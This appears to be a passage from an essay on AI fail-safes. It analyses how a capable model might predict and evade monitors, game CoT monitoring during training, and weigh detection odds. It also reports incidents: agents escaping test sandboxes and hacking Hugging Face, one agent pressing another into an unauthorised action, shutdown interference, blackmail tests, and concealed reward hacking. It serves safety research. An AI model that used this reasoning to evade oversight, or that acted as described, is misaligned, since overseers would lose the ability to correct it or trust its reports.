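Same-length preferences have a drawback, but a designer can limit it by not letting the agent control how long a run lasts. If the company decides that a job will last until five o'clock, the agent has no choice of lengths to randomise over and can do its best until then. People could extend the run if more time would be valuable. This works less well for a robot that has to avoid falling down stairs, or an agent that has to keep its own server running, because looking after itself is part of the job.

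## Whether a more capable system can anticipate the fallback

A system with a reason to defeat its fail-safe may still be unable to do so, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligent one would succeed. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their book about the dangers of superintelligence, they argue that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until people could no longer respond. They add that it would know its own weak points, and those of its operators, better than the operators did, and would plan around one as obvious as being unplugged.

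The argument has four premises:

1. The system knows that it has a fail-safe, or infers it.
2. It can predict what will set off the trigger.
3. It has some course of action that serves its objective without setting off the trigger.
4. It prefers that course to the alternatives.

If all four premises are true, the result is a strategic failure, however reliable the parts of the fail-safe are. An operator can block the argument by making any one premise false. The premises are not independent, because a more capable system is more likely to satisfy the first three together. Their probabilities therefore can't simply be multiplied, so giving each premise an even chance does not imply a risk of one in 16.

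### Knowing that a fail-safe exists

The first premise is the easiest to satisfy. Language models are trained on public text, and companies publish much about their safeguards. Anthropic has explained how Claude Code's classifier works, and Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model has 217 pages, according to the commentator Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Zvi complains that Google keeps the details of its defences vague to protect trade secrets. This vagueness may hide how a fail-safe works, but any model trained on text about AI safety has grounds to infer that one exists, and a visible refusal confirms it.

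Operators have more control over what a system learns from its own experience. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong proposed resetting an oracle after each run, which prevents some long-term plans, and running it on simulated computers nested inside one another. He expected less from restricting what people told the oracle, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question, and the people asking would not know how much they had revealed.

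### Random faults and chosen actions

The second premise, about prediction, determines how far the usual reliability figures can be trusted. Suppose three monitors check every plan an agent proposes, and each independently misses 1% of harmful plans. A harmful plan produced by a random fault then gets past all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose an agent can search a million different harmful plans and predict exactly how each monitor will respond to each one. It has no need to submit a plan at random, because it can look for one that no monitor will flag. The chance that the million plans include at least one is

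1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The monitors are the same in both cases, but their error rates apply to typical harmful plans, and the agent now submits atypical ones.

The 63% figure depends heavily on perfect prediction. Suppose the agent recognises every plan that would pass but also wrongly clears a few that the monitors would flag, then picks at random from the plans it has cleared. The table shows what happens to its single attempt.

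| Share of flaggable plans the agent wrongly clears | Wrongly cleared plans, on average | Chance that its plan passes | Chance that the monitors catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

An agent that misjudges only one plan in 10,000 is a very good predictor, yet the monitors would still catch it 99 times out of 100. This is a strong argument against assuming that a clever system will find the gap. But the agent would get through about 10,000 times as often as a random fault, so an operator who relied on the one-in-a-million figure would greatly underestimate the risk.

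### Blind spots that monitors share

Multiplying failure rates works only if the safeguards fail independently, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether AI safety techniques share ways of failing. Even techniques built by separate teams can fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty alone are enough to make independently developed programs fail together. Suppose 1% of harmful plans are hard to recognise, and each of the three monitors misses half of those and about 0.5% of the rest. Each monitor then misses about 1% overall, but a hard plan has a one in eight chance of getting past all three, so together they miss about one harmful plan in 800.

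A million harmful plans would then include about 1,250 that pass. The agent that misjudges one plan in 10,000 would succeed about 93% of the time instead of 1%, which is better than a perfect predictor could do against independent monitors. To assess a system's exposure, an operator should therefore measure how often the monitors fail together before considering how well the system can predict their decisions.

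Evidence so far suggests that AI monitors share blind spots. *Evaluate the Stack* found correlated errors among language models that judged agents' actions, even when the models came from different companies. These errors appeared on ordinary data, and a system looking for shared weaknesses might expose more of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of the same problem in software development, where companies may use similar models to write a program, defend it and test it.

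In a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule-breaking by GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model from the same family. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning, the text that a model produces before it acts. The institute suggested that models from one family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the model missed more with the reasoning, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result fits Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's explanations away from Claude Code's classifier.

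A less capable model can sometimes monitor a more capable one. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its written reasoning. Monitoring was far more effective with the reasoning than with actions and outputs alone. This is compatible with the finding that written reasoning can mislead a monitor, if the reasoning helps when it openly describes what the model is doing and misleads when it offers a plausible excuse.

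### Checks that no one can predict

A capable system may be able to infer a secret threshold from its experience, but it can't predict a fair coin toss, however intelligent it is. Armstrong recommended that people check some of an oracle's answers, chosen at random after the oracle has answered. If they check 1,000 answers thoroughly and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all its answers are bad. This method works only for questions that people could eventually answer themselves.

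Operators can randomise the monitors too. Suppose a company has ten independent monitors, each of which misses 1% of harmful plans, and it draws three at random after the agent has committed to a plan. The agent again searches a million plans and predicts all ten monitors perfectly. The best plan it finds will usually fool four of them, and the chance that all three drawn monitors are among those four is one in 30. The agent's overall chance of success falls from 63% to about 3%, although no plan faces more checks than before. The benefit would shrink if the monitors tended to miss the same plans.

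Random checks are weakest when a few actions are enough to cause harm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, considers an AI that needs five unnoticed actions to escape its developer's control. If the developer checks one action in a thousand, the chance that it checks none of the five is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. Checking half of all actions would reduce this to 3% but require 500 times as many checks. Checking every action of the few kinds that could do irreversible harm, and a sample of the rest, would take less work.

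### Whether a useful course of action remains

The third premise concerns the system's surroundings as much as its intelligence. In a Simplex system, for example, complete information about the fail-safe would give the complex controller no advantage, as long as the switch works and the engineers' model of the machine is right. A chess program that can only output legal moves is similarly limited.

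A general-purpose agent has far more options. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine two equally skilled robbers, one hired to guard a painting in a museum and the other to steal it. The guard may realise that there are countless ways to take the painting, most of which look innocent until it is too late. He could have thought of any one of them, but he can't block them all in advance. A more intelligent thief would make this worse, but the guard is at a disadvantage even against an equal.

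Monitoring is easier than blocking every route beforehand, because the monitor only has to recognise a harmful course of action while it is under way. Monitoring is also more effective if evading it hurts the system's own performance. Zvi interprets Google's tests as showing that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when motivated to do so, but that this makes it worse at hard tasks. If that trade-off persists in stronger models, they could struggle to carry out a demanding plan without leaving readable evidence of it. Google still could not rule out that Argon, without additional protections, was approaching the level at which it might undermine or evade human oversight.

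A system's actions can also defeat a fail-safe, even without deception, by making the fallback too damaging to use. Armstrong noted that an oracle might become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did. Carlsmith's example is an AI that is helping to fight a war when its overseers begin to suspect it. They may still be able to freeze it, but the enemy could then invade. He thinks a safe fallback is available in many cases, so he treats this as a lesser difficulty. The difficulty is greater for a company that has let its older systems and its staff's skills decay.

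### When an attempt pays

A system that sees a gap in the fallback may still have little to gain from using it. In Carlsmith's analysis, an AI "goes rogue" when it prefers its best rogue option to its best alternative. That preference depends on the chance of success, how much the AI wants the result, how much it objects to the means, and how much it dislikes failure.

A simple version compares three numbers. Let G be what the system gains from an undetected attempt, L what it loses if the fail-safe catches it, and d the chance of detection. If making no attempt is worth zero, an attempt pays when

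(1 − d) × G > d × L, which means d < G / (G + L).

For G = 9 and L = 1, the limit is 90%, so a monitor that caught 89% of attempts would not deter this system, even though that rate would be excellent by the standards of most published tests.

Shutdown is a small loss for an AI that expects to stop running soon anyway, although people tend to assume that it is the worst thing that can happen to an AI and therefore a strong deterrent. Suppose a system that is shut down loses one point for each month it would otherwise have run, while G stays at 9.

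| Time until expected replacement | Loss from an early shutdown | Detection rate needed to deter an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 36 | 20% |
| 1 year | 12 | 43% |
| 3 months | 3 | 75% |
| 1 month | 1 | 90% |
| About a week | 0.25 | 97% |

AI companies replace their models quickly. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after about three months. A model that expected a similar schedule would be near the 75% row at launch and move down the table as its replacement approached.

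If a fail-safe only blocks an action and lets the agent carry on, the agent may lose nothing by trying, in which case any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. An operator can limit this by stopping the whole task after the fail-safe has blocked a few serious actions, though false alarms would then end some harmless tasks.

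The loss also depends on what people do after an alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that when models planned to escape AI companies' control, the companies found reasons to dismiss the incidents instead of taking the models offline. If they are right, a system with access to reports of those incidents could reasonably predict a mild response.

Deterrence depends on the system's estimate of d rather than its true value. A system that underestimates its monitors may make an attempt and fail, but the attempt is still dangerous for its operators if the estimate was only slightly wrong. This complicates the case for secrecy, because hiding every detail makes the trigger harder to predict but also gives the system less evidence that the trigger works. Operators could publish a monitor's detection rate and keep its design and timing secret.

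Zvi quotes written reasoning in which Argon rejects a piece of misconduct because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", which may be an example of deterrence by exposure. This is evidence that a current model can connect an action with how people would later discover and describe it. It is harder to tell whether the prospect of discovery led Argon to reject the misconduct, since written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced a model.

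Carlsmith opposes threatening AIs with punishment, for moral and prudential reasons. He would rather make cooperation more attractive. If cooperating is worth R to the system, an attempt pays only when

d < (G − R) / (G + L).

With G = 9, L = 1 and R = 4, the detection rate needed falls from 90% to 50%. The reward might be limited control over some computing power, or a say in what happens to future copies of the model. The system has to want the reward, and a developer who doesn't understand its motives may not know what to offer. Carlsmith suggests offering something useful for many goals, such as resources, though this may conflict with the aim of limiting the system's options.

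The system must also believe the offer. Developers often test models with invented situations and false opportunities to misbehave, and Carlsmith points out that an AI used to such treatment may not trust a genuine promise. He recommends keeping a communication channel that people never use to deceive the AI. A powerful enough system might still turn down a generous and believable offer, because it could take more than anyone would give it. He is therefore most hopeful about rewards for weaker AIs and for AIs whose goals can be satisfied with modest resources.

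### How training can find the gap without a plan

In the calculations so far, the agent has to predict the monitors because it cannot test its plans on them. During training, however, a system may get millions of attempts, and if the monitor's verdict affects its reward, it can learn by trial and error instead. Training reinforces behavior that gets more reward, and misconduct the monitor misses gets more reward than misconduct it catches. The system can therefore learn to pass the monitor regularly without knowing it exists, so only the third of the four premises has to be true.

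Google came across an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The model could therefore improve its score either by reward hacking less or by writing about it less.

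In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61% over the run, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't disclose rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while disclosed ones fell by about a tenth. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably become more common.

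Google's analysis covered one small run, not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's finding that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run after the company had removed the reasoning from view, which makes the explanation more convincing. The result could have occurred without the model planning to mislead anyone.

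A model can learn to leave influences out of its stated reasoning even when nobody penalises disclosure. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded them for giving those answers. After ordinary training, 88% of the responses exploited a hint without revealing it in the reasoning. The figure was 6% when the researchers taught a model to acknowledge the influence of hints before this training. Developers can apparently influence whether a model learns to disclose what affected its answer, at least in a simple setting where they know what it should disclose.

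Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for mistakes similar to Google's. The CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning. Redwood argues that if a company can't be confident it has kept pressure on the CoT out of training, outsiders can't rely on its safety assessments. This applies to a fail-safe triggered by a monitor that reads the CoT, because the company may keep quoting an error rate it measured before training changed what the monitor sees.

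Greater capability may make the problem worse. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports experiments in which models trained for ability also learned exploitative shortcuts. The shortcuts carried over to new tasks and became more frequent as the models became more capable.

A habit of this kind can apply in fewer situations than a plan would. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study of a version of Claude they had deliberately trained on badly flawed tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model learned to cheat on graded work but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on requests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" unless the researchers presented the request as graded work. A system pursuing a hidden objective would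 have less reason to limit its misbehavior in this way.

Habits and plans call for different defences. Deterrence doesn't work against a habit, because the system isn't weighing gains and losses. A second monitor that had no part in training has a good chance of catching a habit that training fitted to the first, because the habit won't adapt by itself. A planning system might adapt as soon as it learned of the second monitor.

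The obvious remedy is to keep a system's monitors out of its training. According to Zvi, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. But *CoT Monitoring* found that including the monitor in training produced more capable and better aligned agents as long as the optimization pressure was light, so leaving it out gives up that benefit. A team can also apply this pressure indirectly, by adjusting a model until the alarms stop and then releasing that version. This selects for a model that doesn't set off the alarms, even if they never affected a reward.

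### Limiting what the system can do

Critics of the anticipation argument often point out that intelligence is only one advantage. The operators decide which tools a system has, what it can read, and where its hardware is. They can also place the stop mechanism outside the software the system runs on. A more intelligent system still has to act in a world it can't fully predict. If a plan depends on 50 independent predictions about people and machines, and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 36%.

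That last reply is sound for long plans with no room for correction, but weaker in general. If predictions are right 99.9% of the time, the same plan works 95% of the time. A system can also adjust as it goes, and some harms take only one or two steps. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that human computer security is poor and that an AI could be running elsewhere before anyone noticed, so controlling the original building would help much less.

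Carlsmith calls the operators' side of this contest "option control" and takes both positions seriously. He thinks the main obstacle is what he calls superhuman strategies. People could not have thought of some of these in advance, and would not recognise others as harmful even while watching them. Operators can't close every gap beforehand if they can't foresee every strategy, but monitoring might still stop the strategies they missed. If people also can't recognise a strategy as harmful, human monitoring fails too.

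He lists several measures that make such strategies harder. Developers can restrict an AI's tools, communication and information, and give parts of its work to weaker models that they trust more. They can secure the software and hardware it runs on and, where possible, prove mathematically that parts of the software behave as specified. Better security in other organisations would leave an escaped AI with fewer places to go. None of these measures depends on guessing the AI's plan, though a superintelligence might find ways around them that people had not considered.

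Carlsmith expects that people would need superhuman help to block superhuman strategies reliably. If they could get it from AI systems they had good reason to trust, he thinks monitoring could play an important part even against a superintelligence. Without such systems, they would have to use untrusted AIs to monitor one another, which he calls "extremely dicey". Operators could restrict communication between these AIs and test whether the monitors flag planted examples of misconduct. But the monitors might have superhuman strategies for colluding with the system they were watching, and people would be no better placed to recognise those.

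He therefore sees option control as most useful for AIs that are capable enough to help with safety research but not yet able to overpower human defences. If it works on these AIs, they could provide trustworthy help in controlling the next generation. He thinks that by the time developers build a full superintelligence, they will also need a mature science of shaping AI systems' motivations. Partial restrictions can still matter for stronger systems, he adds, because an attempt is less attractive when it is less likely to succeed.

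On superintelligence, Carlsmith is thus closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than to someone who expects an off switch to be enough. He differs from them mainly in how much he expects from the period before superintelligence, when systems can outperform people at many tasks but still misjudge their monitors often enough to get caught. Operators can prolong that period by using monitors with different weaknesses, checking at random, and keeping those monitors out of training.

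## What incidents and tests have shown, and what a passed test proves

A period in which AI systems still get caught is useful only if their operators notice the evidence. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had exceeded their limits, mostly during the companies' own tests, and that some of these incidents had gone unnoticed for months.

### OpenAI's July 2026 tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal tests of how well several models could attack software. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but in July they got around that restriction and then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages and divided up the work. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

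An OpenAI team had seen early signs in late May, including forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not realise how significant those signs were. Staff repaired the affected service and resumed the tests. The agents were online again by 8 July and had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were behind it. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs, and disclosed its role two days later.

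OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The incident is good evidence that agents can get through a barrier meant to confine them, but weaker evidence that they can evade a working monitor, because none was running.

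The agents also had no safe way to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but thought the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the continued attacks could not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

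OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests, and it is rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies the fail-closed principle to people, because staff who are still uncertain must stop the activity. A fast agent can still do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

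Automatic shutdown can fail even when monitoring works. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, describes another OpenAI test in which an agent gained internet access it should not have had. The monitor detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent kept running for more than two hours.

Outsiders have examined only part of the July incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their analysis covers much of what the agents did, but those dates exclude the warnings in May and the alert that ended the incident.

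### Anthropic's search through its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing their transcripts. It reported that the incidents it found involved three models and dated back as far as April. The models had received their usual safety training, but the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products were not in place. ynet reports that in September the company disclosed another break-in, which an early version of Claude had carried out in January and an earlier review had missed.

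Anthropic then widened its search beyond cybersecurity and reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than those it had disclosed earlier.

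Some of the cases look like ordinary mistakes. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and it went no further, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

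The table compares how long the companies took to notice.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| Claude sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Earliest incidents in Anthropic's July review | April | 23 July | At least 12 weeks |
| An early Claude breaks into outside systems | January | August | About 7 months |

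These delays are far too long for a fail-safe. The reported incidents are also weak evidence of how often such things happen, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them than one that doesn't.

Anthropic has since added a real-time trigger. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also tested its automatic detection and blocking tools on the cases in its October report, and that the tools blocked every one. But Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence of how the tools would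 handle unforeseen ones. The company is keeping most of its internal tests off the live internet until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable.

### Experiments with shutdown

Researchers have also found this persistence in experiments on shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, several of which sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Thorstad recounts another experiment, in which Claude 4 threatened a fictional supervisor who was about to shut it down.

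Thorstad, whose theoretical objections to the shutdown argument concern what an agent would do in a catastrophe, also doubts that these experiments support that argument. The models in the study by Schlatter and colleagues were solving maths problems, and continuing would have harmed nobody. It was also a single study of a single task, and the models differed greatly. A request to allow shutdown cut interference to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, both made by OpenAI, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

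Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter measure, counting any response other than immediate compliance as a failure. With the original instructions, the model complied immediately in only 7% of runs. Warning the model that it might be shut down and should allow it raised this to 84%. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took precedence over the maths and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all of another 1,000 runs, even after they told it that a newer model would replace it.

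The researchers concluded that the behaviour came from ambiguity about which instruction mattered more, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Clearer instructions written by Schlatter and colleagues had not removed the behaviour completely, and worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them.

One reader replied that a model might still recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful but give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, developers can add a sentence to the prompt only for each case they think of, and the false police tip is a small example of one they hadn't. The DeepMind researchers' explanation fits the data at least as well, and they regard the results as a warning about accidents caused by unclear instructions.

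Keeping the switch out of the model's reach, as Sha requires of Simplex systems, would prevent the interference whatever the model's motive. Clear instructions about when to stop are still worth writing, because they take almost no effort and made a large difference in both studies.

### Gemini 4 Argon and METR's review

More recent tests have also been reassuring. Dragan and Popa report that Google ran tests designed to tempt Gemini 4 Argon with opportunities to sabotage the monitoring meant to keep it safe, and the model took none of them. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading.

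The weight the sabotage result deserves depends partly on how natural the tests seemed to the model. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* discusses tests in which earlier Gemini models committed sabotage less often when researchers removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the prompt. If a few words can make misconduct more frequent, other details of a test might make it rarer. The Argon result is encouraging for the situations Google tested, but it would be more convincing if it held across many wordings and settings.

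A low estimate of risk can also rest on what a model cannot do. In an August 2026 assessment of its models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

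Jurkovic and colleagues called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no cuts to the review, but it could have cut any part or vetoed publication, so a critical verdict is easier to believe than a favourable one would have been.

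If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, the reassurance weakens as they improve. An operator would need separate evidence that the safeguards work, and most of that evidence comes from tests.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a company runs 300 independent trials of its AI agent, and the agent never interferes with its fail-safe. The formula that Gao used for false alarms applies here too. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n clean trials is 3/n. For the thousand clean runs in the DeepMind experiment, the limit is about 0.3%.

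A limit of 1% is weak protection for a heavily used system. An agent doing 10,000 tasks a day could fail 100 times a day without contradicting the test result. To show that failures occur in fewer than one task in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

The limit also applies only if deployment resembles the trials. In almost the same environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate was below 0.3% with one set of instructions and 93% with another. Nobody could have inferred the second figure from the first. A test can also overstate the danger. The July tests lacked the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public product. When OpenAI used them, it found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure.

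The trials may also not be independent. If a company tests 100 variations on each of three scenarios, and the agent's conduct depends only on the scenario, the 300 tests amount to only three trials. Three clean trials put the limit at 63%, which is too high to give much assurance.

In November 2026, Anthropic similarly wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Anthropic advised developers to state their statistical uncertainty and record how they set up each test so that others could repeat it. Developers should also say whether training used the test or anything like it, since Google's accident with written reasoning showed that a measure can improve while the conduct it is meant to track gets worse.

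### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes trials an unreliable guide to behaviour in deployment, and running more trials cannot fix this. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, but might fail when it thinks the situation is real. Only the trials it doesn't recognise as tests provide any information about those possible failures. The table shows what 300 trials without a failure would then prove.

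| Share of tests the agent recognises | Informative trials | Limit on its failure rate when it sees no test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% |
| 50% | 150 | 2% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

The company usually doesn't know which row applies. It can count the runs in which the model writes that it might be in a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

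Anthropic met this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025. One set of tests put the model in three extreme scenarios to see whether it would, for example, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. In the model's system card, quoted by Willison, Anthropic declined to report the full results because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios. Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

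The Jerusalem Post later reported Anthropic's finding that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resorted to blackmail and had perfect scores on tests for this kind of misconduct. The improvement may be real, since Anthropic had changed its training data and methods. But Anthropic had been unwilling to trust the test results of Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, and it still treats the problem as unsolved.

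Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Zvi found much higher evaluation awareness in Argon, though the evidence on how much it affected the results was mixed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs of evaluation awareness, and says the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In the DeepMind experiment, a model sometimes failed to comply with a shutdown it had been warned about. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. It may have treated the shutdown as a puzzle to solve. In tests of deception, some earlier Gemini models also produced reasoning that they should deceive in order to pass. Test results can therefore exaggerate the danger when a model fails, as well as hide it when a model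 passes.

Making tests more realistic helps, but it is hard to build a perfectly realistic test of a dangerous situation without creating the danger. In the July incidents at both companies, the models' capabilities, tools and targets were real enough to do damage, and the models had fewer safeguards than the public products. Ordinary work is a safer source of realistic cases. An operator can sample real tasks after they finish, when the model can no longer change what it did, although these samples will rarely include an emergency.

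### When the model outgrows the result

A test result describes one version of a system, and companies keep replacing their systems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

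Such delays matter more as progress gets faster. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The models appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. If so, a six-month-old test result is now about as outdated as a year-old one was before. Some members of METR's team disagreed about the estimate, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish.

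Tests can also stop being informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Such tests can no longer show that a new model is much stronger than the last.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. It also says that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The two problems can occur together, because a more capable model has more ways to defeat a fail-safe and is likely to be better at noticing that a situation is artificial.

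### The first-try problem

A weak fail-safe may pass every test for years because no system has yet been able to defeat it. Tests on such systems can't distinguish it from a strong fail-safe, since both would pass. The first system able to defeat it may therefore be its first real test, and in a serious emergency there may be no chance for another.

Engineers often face a milder version of this problem. They don't cause a meltdown to test a reactor's emergency systems, but they can test the parts under known pressures and extrapolate with some confidence. An AI safeguard must also withstand the system's own ability to find a way round it, which nobody can measure as precisely.

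The best reply is that ability usually grows in steps, so a system that can occasionally defeat a fail-safe should appear before one that can do so reliably. Suppose each model makes 10,000 attempts before the next one arrives, and the chance of success per attempt starts at one in 100,000 and rises tenfold with each model.

| Model | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
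|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Second | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Third | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Fourth | 1 in 100 | 100 | Nearly 100% |

The operator would almost certainly see a success by the third model, while the fail-safe still stopped 999 attempts in 1,000. But if progress jumped from the first model to the fourth, the operator would have a 90% chance of getting no warning before about 100 successes.

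The calculation assumes that weak systems try and fail. An agent that tries only when it expects to succeed will leave no record of failures to learn from. But the agents in OpenAI's tests acted for months in ways that left traces, and one group caused an outage. Current systems therefore provide early warnings at least some of the time.

Those warnings help only if people act on them. OpenAI had nearly eight weeks between the first signs and the alert that ended the incident, and it used the time to restart the tests. Its main problem was that it had no reliable way to get the evidence to somebody with the authority to stop them. An operator can improve how warnings reach that person without waiting for a more capable model.

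### Drills and deliberate faults

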